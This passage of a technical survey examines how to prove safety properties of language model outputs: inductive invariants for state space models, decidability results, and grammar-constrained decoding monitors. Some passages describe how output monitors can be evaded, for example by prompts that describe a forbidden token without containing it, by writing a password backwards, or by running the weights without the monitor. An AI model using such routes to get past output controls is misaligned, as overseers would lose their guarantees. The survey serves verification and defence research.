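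*Anchored Decoding* (2026) proves a bound by induction over tokens, but it changes the decoder instead of verifying the model. It compares the distribution used for sampling with that of a second model, which it treats as safe. At each step, it finds the token whose probability has increased by the largest factor relative to the safe model and adds the logarithm of that factor to a running total. After T tokens, the total is at most kT, where k is the allowance per token, so any output is at most e^(kT) times as likely as it would be under the safe model. With k = 0.01, the limit is a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens but about 22,000 after 1,000, so the method sets a maximum length in advance.

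## The case for models whose memory has a fixed size

The invariant method that Jacoby and colleagues used on recurrent networks does not work on transformers, because a transformer's cache grows with every token. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) notes that the language models RWKV, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet instead carry all earlier text in a state of fixed size. Replacing attention with such a state would again give verifiers a loop over a fixed list of variables.

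### A layer with a fixed-size state

One equation describes the state space layer, the building block of models such as Mamba. In the notation of Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, x_t is the vector for the token at position t, h_t is the layer's state after reading it, and

h_t = gate(x_t) · h_(t−1) + inc(x_t).

The gate sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and the increment adds new information. The layer computes its output from h_t and x_t alone. In a diagonal model such as Mamba, the gate multiplies each number in the state separately. In a time-invariant model, the gate is the same for every token.

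Linear attention has the same form. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, explain how removing the softmax from ordinary attention produces it. Without the softmax, the layer no longer has to revisit all the earlier keys and values for each new query. It can add up the products of keys and values in advance, which gives a matrix of fixed size, and apply each query to that matrix.

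Suppose the state h is a single number that starts at 0, the gate is at most 0.9 in size, and the increment is at most 1 in size. Then "h lies between −10 and 10" is an inductive invariant, because it holds at the start, and if it holds before a step, the new state is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 in size. The same bound holds for any number of steps, whereas the bound on Jacoby and colleagues' toy network widened over time.

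If the gate is at most a and each increment is at most m, the same argument gives a bound of m/(1 − a). The argument fails for the simplest linear attention, where the gate is exactly 1 and the sum of repeated increments can exceed any limit. Trained gates can also come very close to 1, and a gate of 0.999999 gives a bound of a million times m.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, avoid this problem for a layer of the Mamba type, because its increment shrinks as its gate approaches 1. Each number in the state follows

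h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + (1 − a_t) · c_t,

where a_t lies between 0 and 1 and c_t depends on the input. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and c_t. If c_t never exceeds M in size, neither does a state that starts at 0, however close a_t comes to 1. Each block begins with layer normalisation, which limits its input, so interval arithmetic gives a value of M that holds for every text.

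Humphries and Midgley checked the invariant argument with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but in a common 16-bit format, some gates in one of their trained models round to exactly 1, and the update is then no longer an average.

### From bounded numbers to a claim about text

These invariants bound the numbers inside the model, but under softmax sampling they do not rule out any text. To prove something about the output, a verifier needs a further claim, such as "in every state in this region, token x has a probability below ε".

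In the one-number example, suppose the score of token x equals h and some allowed token always scores 24. Since h never exceeds 10, the probability of x at temperature 1 is at most exp(10 − 24), or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, at every step. Greedy decoding never selects x. With sampling, the chance that x appears in 1,000 tokens is below 0.1%.

A lower bound on the end token's probability removes the need for a length cap. If, in every state in the region, x has a probability of at most ε and the end token has a probability of at least δ, the chance of ever writing x is at most ε/δ. With δ = 0.001, the example again gives a bound below 0.1%, but for responses of any length.

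In a real model, the scores depend on the states of all the layers and on the latest token. But the number of inputs is the same at every step, so a verifier could check the claim once on a single feed-forward network, as in the snapshot method.

However, the claim itself may be false. Under softmax sampling, the model can write any text, so the region must include the state that each possible text produces. Some of those texts are instructions to write x that describe it without containing it. After such a text, a model that follows instructions well would give x a high probability.

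A verifier could allow for such states if the model rarely reaches them. The supermartingale certificates of the previous section assign a number V to every prefix. For a fixed-state model, V could depend on only the state and the latest token, with high values in the dangerous states. The verifier would then have to show, again by examining one step, that V does not rise on average from any state in the region.

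### How hard the general problem becomes

Alsmann and Lange examine state space models that read an input once and accept or reject it. They ask how hard it is to decide whether a given model accepts any input at all. Their results depend on the precision of the numbers and the permitted length of the input:

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
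| Precision logarithmic in the input length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Input length at most n, with n in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Input length at most n, with n in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant precision (at least 6 bits) | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Precision given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Precision given in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

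The undecidability proof uses Minsky machines, which are counter machines with two counters. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it reaches its final state. For any machine, Alsmann and Lange build a three-layer model that accepts an input only if it is a correct log of a successful run. The first layer adds up the changes to the counters. The second checks each step against the machine's table, and the third counts errors.

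To check a step, the second layer needs the machine's previous state. It stores each bit of the log with the update h_t = h_(t−1)/4 + x_t. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 produce the values 1, 0.25 and 1.0625. If the value is between 1 and 13/12, the latest bit is 1 and the one before it was 0. The other three combinations have separate ranges, so a small feed-forward network can recover the previous bit. The counters never exceed the length of the log, so logarithmic precision is enough to store them, and the problem remains undecidable.

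Deciding whether a model accepts any input of up to n symbols is in NP if n is written in unary, because an algorithm can guess such an input and run the model on it. Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is also NP-hard by reducing zero-one integer programming to it. A simple case of zero-one integer programming is deciding whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12. Each input symbol adds one of these numbers to the model's state, which also counts how often each symbol occurs. The model accepts if the total is 12 and no symbol occurs twice, as for the input that selects 3 and 9.

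If precision is constant, a model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number has at most 2^(Ldb) combined states. If a state occurs twice while the model reads an accepted input, removing the symbols read between the two occurrences leaves a shorter accepted input. An algorithm can therefore check whether the model accepts any input by guessing one symbol at a time, up to an exponential length, while storing only the current state and a counter. This takes polynomial space, so the problem is in PSPACE by Savitch's theorem.

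The hardness proof starts from linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events in a sequence. Deciding whether some finite sequence satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete. Alsmann and Lange's model reads the sequence backwards and keeps one number for each part of the formula. For "a until b", the number becomes 1 if b is true now, or if a is true now and the number was already 1. The model uses the truth value of a as the gate and that of b as the increment, and caps the result at 1. The proof needs a gate that depends on the input, so it does not apply to time-invariant models. It remains open whether the problem is easier for those models.

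The PSPACE method also works for greedy generation, because the state and the latest token determine every later token. To decide whether some prompt of any length leads to HALT, an algorithm can guess the prompt token by token, then run the model until it outputs HALT or has run long enough that it must be in a loop.

### The number of states in a real model

Bergsträßer and colleagues calculate that a recurrent network storing D numbers of k bits each has 2^(kD) states when treated as an automaton. Humphries and Midgley trained a small model with Mamba-type layers to predict stock prices. Its two blocks have 128 channels each, and each channel holds 16 numbers, for a total of 4,096. State space models often use 32 bits for each of the numbers in their state. For example, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes code for Mamba-3 that accumulates the state in this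 format.

Lindqvist and Orvieto studied language models with about 340 million parameters. Their estimates of recall imply a state of about 130,000 numbers in each layer. At 32 bits per number, the automata have these sizes:

| Memory | Numbers | Bits | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphries and Midgley, both blocks | 4,096 | 131,072 | About 10^39,457 |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto, one layer | About 130,000 | About 4.1 million | About 10^1,250,000 |

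By comparison, a transformer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 8,192 has about 10^40,960 possible contexts. The small price model has nearly as many states, and a single layer of the language model has far more. Checking every case is therefore no easier for a model with a fixed-size memory.

Fixed-size memory still makes verification easier in theory. For diagonal state space models with constant precision, deciding whether a model accepts any input needs only polynomial memory, whereas the same problem is EXPSPACE-complete for the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied. A fast algorithm for these state space models is unlikely but not ruled out. However, a recurrent network may have to be exponentially larger than a transformer that does the same task, so any practical benefit has to come from invariants that each cover a huge number of states.

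### What verifiers have proved so far

No published method appears to verify text generation by Mamba, RWKV or linear attention. Apart from work on networks designed to contract, such as the jailbreak detector in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the closest work certifies classifiers and single blocks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study small two-layer classifiers of film reviews that read a context of any length before the review. Their method replaces each number with a range and computes how the ranges change from step to step. If the gates are diagonal and never negative, repeating the update adds no error, so any looseness comes from computing the ranges of the gates and increments.

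One of their certificates covers a context that repeats the same passage any number of times, with small changes to each copy. For ordinarily trained models, it certified at most 0.5% of the reviews. After training for the certificate, one type of model reached 83.7% accuracy and kept its answer under synonym substitutions for 72.2% of the reviews, however often the passage was repeated. However, because these models had a cap on how long information could persist, they retained no detectable trace of the review after 4,096 further tokens. On a separate memory task, a looser cap preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

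Another certificate covers every context that uses only a given set of tokens, which is closer to what generation requires. When the set held one neutral token, the Mamba model trained for certification kept its answer on 85.5% of the reviews. The method certified none of the reviews with sets of eight or 64 tokens, and a language model under softmax sampling can choose from tens of thousands of tokens.

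Humphries and Midgley bound how much a block's output can change when its input changes slightly. Their bounds hold at every length, but are about 300,000 to three million times larger than the changes their attacks found. When they computed a bound around one particular input instead of for all inputs, it was at most 13 times larger than those changes. The invariant region evidently includes many combinations of values that do not occur together in practice.

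Ranges can be even less useful for newer architectures. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduces complex-valued gates, which rotate pairs of numbers as well as rescaling them. Xie and Alanwar illustrate the problem with an update that turns the pair (a, b) into (0.6(a + b), 0.6(b − a)). Each step brings the point (a, b) about 15% closer to (0, 0). But if a verifier tracks only a range for each number, and both ranges run from −r to r, they grow to −1.2r to 1.2r after one step. After 50 steps they are about 9,000 times as wide as at the start. Using circles instead of ranges solves this when the rotation is fixed. Xie and Alanwar leave open what shape would work when the rotation depends on the token.

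### What a fixed memory loses

A model with a fixed-size memory cannot retain unlimited text exactly. A state of 4.1 million bits can distinguish at most 2^(4.1 million) texts, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it cannot store every possible text longer than about 277,000 tokens. Real models lose information much sooner because the items they store interfere with one another.

For example, suppose a linear attention layer has two-dimensional keys and one-dimensional values. It stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so its state is (5, 7). The query (0, 1) correctly returns 7. If the layer then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (11, 15) and the same query returns 15, because at most two keys can avoid overlapping in two dimensions.

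Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the number of associations a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each association took up about 36 numbers in the state, so they predicted that one layer of their language models could recall about 3,600. They then trained single layers on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. A DeltaNet layer, which corrects what is already stored under a key before adding to it, recalled 3,442 pairs, and a plain linear attention layer recalled 3,018. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also found that recall rises with state size, while softmax attention averaged at least 99.9% recall in every setting tested.

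Improving recall therefore makes verification harder. Each additional association takes 36 numbers of 32 bits each, which adds 1,152 bits to the state and multiplies the number of automaton states by about 10^347.

Ordinary training also leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four linear-attention models and a softmax model on the same 15 billion tokens. The models predicted most tokens about equally well, but differed most when a rare word appeared again after the same preceding token, at least 512 tokens after its first mention. In those cases, the linear models gave the correct token roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times less probability than the softmax model did. Repeating sentences within the training text and giving more weight to predictions that depend on distant context closed the long-distance gap to the ordinarily trained softmax model, but slightly worsened general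 language modelling. Weak recall is partly a result of training, but better recall still uses the state that a verifier has to cover.

### Hybrid models still have a growing memory

Many developers combine the two designs. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-weight families that do this. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, Jamba interleaves Mamba and attention layers, and Falcon-H1 runs Mamba and attention side by side within each block.

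Each attention layer in a hybrid keeps a cache of keys and values. In a 32-layer model with Qwen3.5's pattern, eight layers have caches that grow with each token. Their combined size is smaller than in a pure transformer, but the number of variables still has no limit, so the snapshot method fails for the same reason.

The attention cache, which grows with the context, also holds the information that matters most for exact strings. Afendulev and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items from the context when they had only the cache, but found none with only the recurrent state. When the context instead contained an instruction to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the accuracy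 and the cache alone about 1%.

Deleting half of the memory puts a model in an unusual condition, so the researchers also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second. An invariant on the recurrent state might therefore help to prove properties of a hybrid's language or style, but it would be of little use in proving whether the model repeats a password from its context.

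### What would settle the question

A convincing positive result would be a proof about a released language model with a fixed-size state, using the arithmetic the model actually runs in. The proof would have to identify a region that contains the state after every permitted prompt and show that no selectable token can move the state outside it. It would also have to show that, throughout the region, the forbidden token never ranks first or its probability stays below a useful limit. The model should recall distant text well, because a model that forgets quickly is easier to certify.

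A negative result would show that good recall makes such proofs impractical. For example, it could show that the description of any suitable region must grow exponentially with the number of associations the model can recall. The existing PSPACE-hardness proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns specially constructed models rather than trained ones.

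## The case for enforcing an invariant during decoding

A proof about constrained decoding concerns only the monitor, the small program that decides which tokens the model may select, so it doesn't have to describe how the model's weights behave in every context, as a proof about the trained model would.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a request for a JSON object with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. An unconstrained model writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`. The content is right, but the output lacks some quotation marks and has an extra comma, so a program that expects JSON rejects it. Constrained decoding produces `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`.

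### Viable prefixes as an invariant

A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines a set of allowed strings, called its language. A prefix is viable if some continuation turns it into a string in the language. In the JSON example, `{"city":` is viable and `{city` is not, because JSON requires quotation marks around names.

The mask is the set of tokens that the decoder may select at one step. After a prefix w, it contains

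- every ordinary token v for which the longer prefix wv is viable, and
- the end token, if w is already a complete string in the language.

As in top-k sampling, the decoder discards all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities.

"The prefix is viable" is now an inductive invariant:

1. **Initiation.** The empty prefix is viable if the language contains at least one string.
2. **Consecution.** If w is viable, the decoder can only add a token v for which wv is also viable.
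3. **The property.** The decoder can select the end token only after a complete string, so every output that finishes with the end token is in the language.

The mask always allows at least one token, because every viable prefix has a continuation that completes it. If that continuation is empty, the mask allows the end token, and otherwise it allows the continuation's first token. Softmax gives this token a positive probability, so the decoder can always rescale the probabilities of the allowed tokens. However, the decoder has to apply the mask before top-k or top-p truncation, which might otherwise discard every allowed token.

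The proof covers only outputs that finish. *Decode-Time Grammars*, a 2026 paper on changing the grammar during generation, notes that an exact mask does not guarantee that generation will terminate or that the output will have the correct meaning.

The same method enforces the password rule from the first section. The language is now the set of all strings without the password, and any prefix without the password is viable because the output could stop there. The mask removes any token that would complete the password, so the invariant that failed consecution under plain softmax sampling now passes. But the model could still write the password backwards, since that string is in the language.

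### Why the proof can ignore the model

The proof by induction holds even if the model always picks the worst token the mask allows, and it doesn't depend on the weights, architecture or temperature. A developer can therefore retrain the model or replace it with a larger one without redoing the proof, as long as the vocabulary stays the same. The halting argument doesn't rule out this kind of enforcement, because a monitor can exclude the token HALT without predicting whether the model would have written it.

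The proof only has to track the monitor's state. For a simple format such as a date, the monitor can be a finite automaton. Nested brackets require a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack. The automaton adds a symbol to the stack at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket.

The parser's stack can grow without limit, like a transformer's cache. An attention head reads the whole cache, but each step of the parser reads and changes only the top of the stack, so standard algorithms can decide whether a prefix is viable however deep the stack is.

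The guarantee holds only when the model runs inside the whole system. As Wadhwa and colleagues objected, anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the monitor.

The invariant does not depend on writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in tokens in any order, so a partial output is a text with gaps. The method in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) accepts a change only if the remaining gaps can still be filled to give a string the grammar allows. In the paper's tests, this less than doubled generation time on average.

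### Tokens and terminals do not line up

Computing the mask is harder than defining it. Most parsers rely on a lexer to group characters into terminals, such as a number or a plus sign, and then check the order of the terminals. A language model's tokens don't always match these terminals. One token may be a whole terminal (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several at once (`}]`). Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this token misalignment and consider it the main source of complexity in programs that compute the mask.

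Lexers also usually take the longest match. They read 12 as one number, not as 1 followed by 2, so a lexer that has just read a 1 cannot determine whether the number is finished.

Bhat and colleagues use a small grammar for sums with parentheses, such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3:

```
E → A   or   A + E
A → N   or   ( E )
```

N stands for a number, which is any run of digits. The vocabulary has nine tokens: `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`. The table shows the mask after two prefixes, both of which leave the lexer in the middle of a number. The second column gives the terminals each token completes, followed by the terminal that can come next.

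| Next token | Terminals | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2` or `12` | N | Allowed | Allowed |
| `+` or `1+` | N + | Allowed | Allowed |
| Space | N space | Allowed | Allowed |
| `(` | N ( | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `)` | N ) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| `)+` | N ) + | Forbidden | Allowed |
| End token | N end | Allowed | Forbidden |

The lexer state is the same in both cases, so the differences come from the parser's stack. After `(1` the stack holds an open parenthesis, which the output has to close before it can end.

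### Computing the mask

The simplest monitor tries every token in the vocabulary at every step. Park and colleagues measured this approach in the program Outlines, using simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, computing each mask took roughly 13 seconds.

Their own algorithm, GreatGramma, does most of the work in advance, once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary:

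1. It builds an automaton for the lexer from the definitions of the terminals.
2. For every lexer state and every token, it records the short terminal sequences that the token can lead to. The second column of the table above is one row of this record.
3. For every combination of lexer and parser state, it sorts these sequences into three groups. In the example, "N +" is allowed with any stack, "N (" is never allowed, and "N )" depends on the stack.

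During generation, the monitor tracks the lexer state and the parser's stack. To build the mask of allowed tokens, it starts with the tokens that are allowed with any stack. It then tests each stack-dependent sequence against the current stack and, if the sequence passes, adds the tokens that lead to it. One test can decide whether many tokens are allowed, since `1`, `2` and `12` all lead to the sequence "N". The decoder then sets the scores of all tokens outside the mask to minus infinity, applies softmax, samples a token and passes it to the monitor.

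With the Llama 3 vocabulary, GreatGramma took two to three minutes to prepare each grammar and 21 to 30 milliseconds to compute each mask. SynCode, an earlier program, needed 37 to 46 minutes of preparation.

Park and colleagues also found that some of the optimised programs were wrong. SynCode removed valid tokens when generating Go. XGrammar could not compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or ran forever on the other two grammars. The induction assumes an exact mask, so it does not cover a program that computes a different one.

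### A machine-checked proof of the algorithm

Bhat and colleagues, who include two of GreatGramma's designers, have since verified a corrected version of the algorithm in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A conference accepted their paper in November 2026. They believe theirs is the first machine-checked, end-to-end proof of a grammar-constrained decoding algorithm for language models.

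The theorem states that after any viable prefix, the monitor allows a token exactly when some continuation after it produces a string in the language. It allows the end token exactly when the prefix is itself in the language. The mask is therefore sound, meaning it never allows a token that makes a valid output impossible, and complete, meaning it never removes one that could lead to a valid output.

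The completeness proof follows an arbitrary valid output token by token and shows that the mask never blocks it. Soundness is harder to prove because the monitor, before allowing a token, checks only that the parser can accept the next few terminals. The soundness proof has to extend this guarantee to a complete output by finding a sequence of terminals that the parser accepts and then a text that the lexer turns into exactly that sequence.

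Such a text might not exist if neighbouring terminals can merge. Suppose a language has both + and ++ as terminals, and its grammar requires a number, two separate plus signs and another number. Without whitespace, the only candidates are texts like 1++2, which the lexer reads as 1, ++ and 2. No valid output exists, but the monitor would allow the first plus sign and then forbid every next token. With whitespace, 1+ +2 is valid.

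The theorem therefore depends on several assumptions:

- Every single character is also a token in the vocabulary.
- No terminal is an empty string.
- The lexer and the parser, each taken separately, have no dead ends.
- Some whitespace character is a universal separator: it ends any terminal before it, belongs to no other terminal, and makes no difference to the parser.

Earlier work left the whitespace assumption implicit. This assumption may exclude languages such as Python and YAML, in which indentation affects meaning. JSON strings can contain spaces, so Bhat and colleagues chose the newline as the separator for their JSON example.

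Real vocabularies can also cause errors. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reused GreatGramma's lexer and found that it rejected some valid text because certain tokenizers split one Unicode character across several tokens.

The proof attempt exposed a bug in the published lexer. For the terminal (ab)*a, which matches a, aba, ababa and so on, the lexer's automaton moves from its start state to an accepting state when it reads a, and returns to the start state when it reads b. The published construction allowed the end token in the start state to permit empty output, so the lexer also accepted the end token after ab, when the terminal was unfinished. Adding a separate start state that the automaton never re-enters fixes this. Of the three checks, consecution held here because ab can still become aba, but the final property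 failed.

The Lean development has about 9,400 lines, roughly ten times as many as the original Python program. It verifies its own version of the algorithm, not the Python code, and that version includes an exponential-time search chosen to keep the proof clear. The theorem applies to any grammar that meets the assumptions, but someone has to prove that each new grammar does. Bhat and colleagues did this for a simplified form of JSON. They do not verify the translation of a grammar description into a lexer and parser, so an error there could still make the monitor enforce the wrong language.

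A correct mask can also be too strict if the lexer does not suit the language. In Java, `List<List<T>>` ends with two closing brackets, but a longest-match lexer reads them as the operator `>>`. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes a monitor that follows several readings at once and lets the parser choose between them.

### From prototypes to fast engines

Early systems targeted code and database queries. PICARD (2021) ran a parser during generation to reject invalid SQL, and Synchromesh (2022) applied constraints to several kinds of code. Outlines (2023) compiled rules into finite automata to prepare masks in advance. XGrammar (2024) and llguidance (2024) were designed to add very little delay. Mündler and colleagues note that commercial providers now let users restrict output to JSON or a grammar.

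XGrammar can determine whether most tokens are valid from the parser's current state alone, so it stores those results and checks only the remaining tokens during generation. Llguidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree of shared prefixes, so rejecting one prefix rules out every token that starts with it.

Agents made preparation time more important, because each request can come with a different set of tools. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests that each drew 10, 100 or 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same overall grammar, but with 500 tools about 96% of the grammars' parts were reusable. XGrammar-2 stores these parts separately and prepares most masks only when generation reaches them. This cut preparation time from over a second to about 10 milliseconds. Generation took at most 6% longer than without constraints. The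 serving programs vLLM and SGLang include XGrammar-2.

The Parser Stack Classification method (PSC), from the other Li and Dong paper, removes the remaining checks. It rests on a theorem that, for any given token, a finite automaton can recognise all the combinations of lexer state and parser stack that allow it. PSC merges the automata for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and returns the whole mask. These are its average times per mask with Llama 3's vocabulary, compared with those of three other engines:

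| Engine | Java | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 26 ms |
| GreatGramma | 21 ms | 8.6 ms |
| Llguidance | 1.4 ms | 0.07 ms |
| PSC | 0.002 ms | 0.002 ms |

PSC's preparation took about 28 seconds for a typical JSON schema, eight minutes for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. This is acceptable for a programming language, whose grammar rarely changes, but not when each request has a new set of tools.

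The two papers' measurements differ widely. In the XGrammar-2 experiments, XGrammar-2 averaged about 0.013 milliseconds per mask for one tool-calling format, and llguidance averaged more than 1 millisecond. The papers used different grammars, software versions and hardware, and each reported its own engine as the fastest. Even a millisecond is short compared with the roughly 15 milliseconds per token that Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured in *JSONSchemaBench* for an unconstrained model with eight billion parameters.

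Constraints can also speed up generation. When the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, such as the rest of a required field name, the engine can add it without running the model. Guidance, a program from the llguidance developers, used this to cut the average time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds on a set of function-calling schemas.

### Which schemas the engines support

Developers usually describe the JSON they want in JSON Schema, a language for specifying fields, types and limits. An engine has to translate the schema into its own rules, and many engines support only some of the language's features. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the resulting output was valid. The table gives the percentages for five of the datasets:

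| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B alone | Guidance | Llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, easy | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, medium | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, hard | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |
| Kubernetes | 56 | 91 | 76 | 7 | 57 | 21 |

The open engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI's engine ran with an OpenAI model, so its figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the harder schemas, but at least 92% of its outputs for the schemas it accepted were valid. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second time limits. The results date from January 2025, before XGrammar-2, and the benchmark comes from the project that develops Guidance.

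In the August 2026 PSC experiments, XGrammar, llguidance, GreatGramma and PSC each gave the right verdict on at least 99.6% of JSON samples. But those tests used only schemas that a conversion script had translated correctly, so they provide little evidence about coverage.

A model may follow a schema rule that the engine doesn't enforce, so a valid output does not show that the engine enforced the whole schema. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of examples that an engine should allow or block. XGrammar let through invalid examples in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

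When an engine drops a rule without warning, the induction still holds, but for a looser language than the user asked for. Testing cannot fully rule this out, since a schema can allow infinitely many objects. Geng and colleagues note that measuring coverage exactly would require formally comparing the schema with the engine's rules.

### What a valid JSON object does not guarantee

The grammar in the Paris example requires a string, a number and one of two units, so it would also accept Rome, 300 days and the wrong unit. A valid object has the right fields and types, but its values may still be wrong.

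The XGrammar-2 paper measured both on a benchmark of function calls, in which a model has to choose a tool and fill in its arguments:

| Model | Valid format, unconstrained | Correct call, unconstrained | Valid format, constrained | Correct call, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 6% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 100% | 81% |
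| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 46% | 100% | 86% |

Constraints helped every model, mainly by preventing malformed calls. But two thirds of the smallest model's calls and 14% of the largest model's were still wrong, and a program that checked only the format would have accepted all of those errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the values separately from the format.

An output grammar may not cover every requirement. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, use language models to plan delivery routes. Their grammar ensures that each route is a well-formed list of existing stops, but such a route can still exceed a vehicle's capacity. A separate program repairs overloaded routes after generation, for example by splitting one in two.

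## How far enforcement reaches beyond syntax

A grammar can force a model to write a well-formed refund request, but it can't ensure that the money goes to the right account. To enforce a rule about meaning, the monitor has to track information that a parser doesn't, such as the type of each variable in a program or the actions an agent has already taken.

The proof by induction carries over from grammars, but it is harder to decide whether a prefix can still be completed.

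### Code that passes a type checker

A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a string of text, and a type checker rejects programs that use a value of the wrong kind. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) studied models writing TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

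An ordinary type checker can't act as the monitor because it judges finished programs. Consider this unfinished one:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` needs a string, but `num` is a number. The program can still become valid if the model adds `.toString()`. Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` instead, and the program did not compile.

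The monitor tracks the declared variables, the type of the current expression (here a number) and the type that the context requires (a string). It then searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string". The monitor therefore allows `.toString` and blocks the comma. The method is sound, since every prefix it accepts has a well-typed completion.

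For models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the constraints cut compilation errors by more than half. When models wrote new code or translated it from another language, the number of programs that performed the task correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, because a well-typed program can still compute the wrong answer. When models repaired code that did not compile, the number of correct repairs rose by 37%.

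### When no exact mask exists

Some rules are easy to check on a finished output but impossible to check on a prefix. Suppose an output must consist of a program, a semicolon and a number n, where the program halts within n steps. We can check a finished output by running the program for n steps. But once the model has written the program and the semicolon, a valid completion exists exactly when the program halts. Deciding this for every program would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can compute an exact mask for this rule.

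When a monitor can't determine whether a token would leave a viable prefix, it can block the token or allow it. Blocking keeps the mask sound, but it can rule out valid outputs and may leave the model with no allowed tokens. If the monitor allows the token instead, the mask stays complete, but the model may continue a prefix that can't lead to a valid output. A check on the finished output can still reject anything invalid, although the model may then produce nothing acceptable.

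*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for such rules. The tool treats a prefix as the set of all syntax trees the finished program could have. This set is usually infinite, but the tool describes it finitely with definitions that refer to themselves, such as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". For each rule, the user writes a function called a pruner, which removes trees that break the rule. If no trees remain, the decoder rejects the prefix.

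In one example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and it has written `1+2`. If the second number ends at 2, the sum contains an even number, so the pruner removes it. With more digits, the number can still become 21 or 221, so the decoder allows the digit 2. It blocks a plus sign, which would end the number at 2.

Nagy and colleagues test two kinds of rule. The first requires the model to rewrite a formula as an equivalent one, where a fixed list of algebraic rewriting rules defines equivalence. The second enforces types in a subset of TypeScript. They note that no monitor for their typing problem can be both sound and complete. They chose completeness, so their monitor keeps every well-typed program but also some prefixes that can't be completed into one.

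They ran three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. The table gives the number of successful runs:

| Decoding method | Equivalent formula (of 150) | Equivalent formula, prompt with code markers (of 150) | TypeScript that compiles (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 0 | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop | 118 | 124 | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 1,035 |

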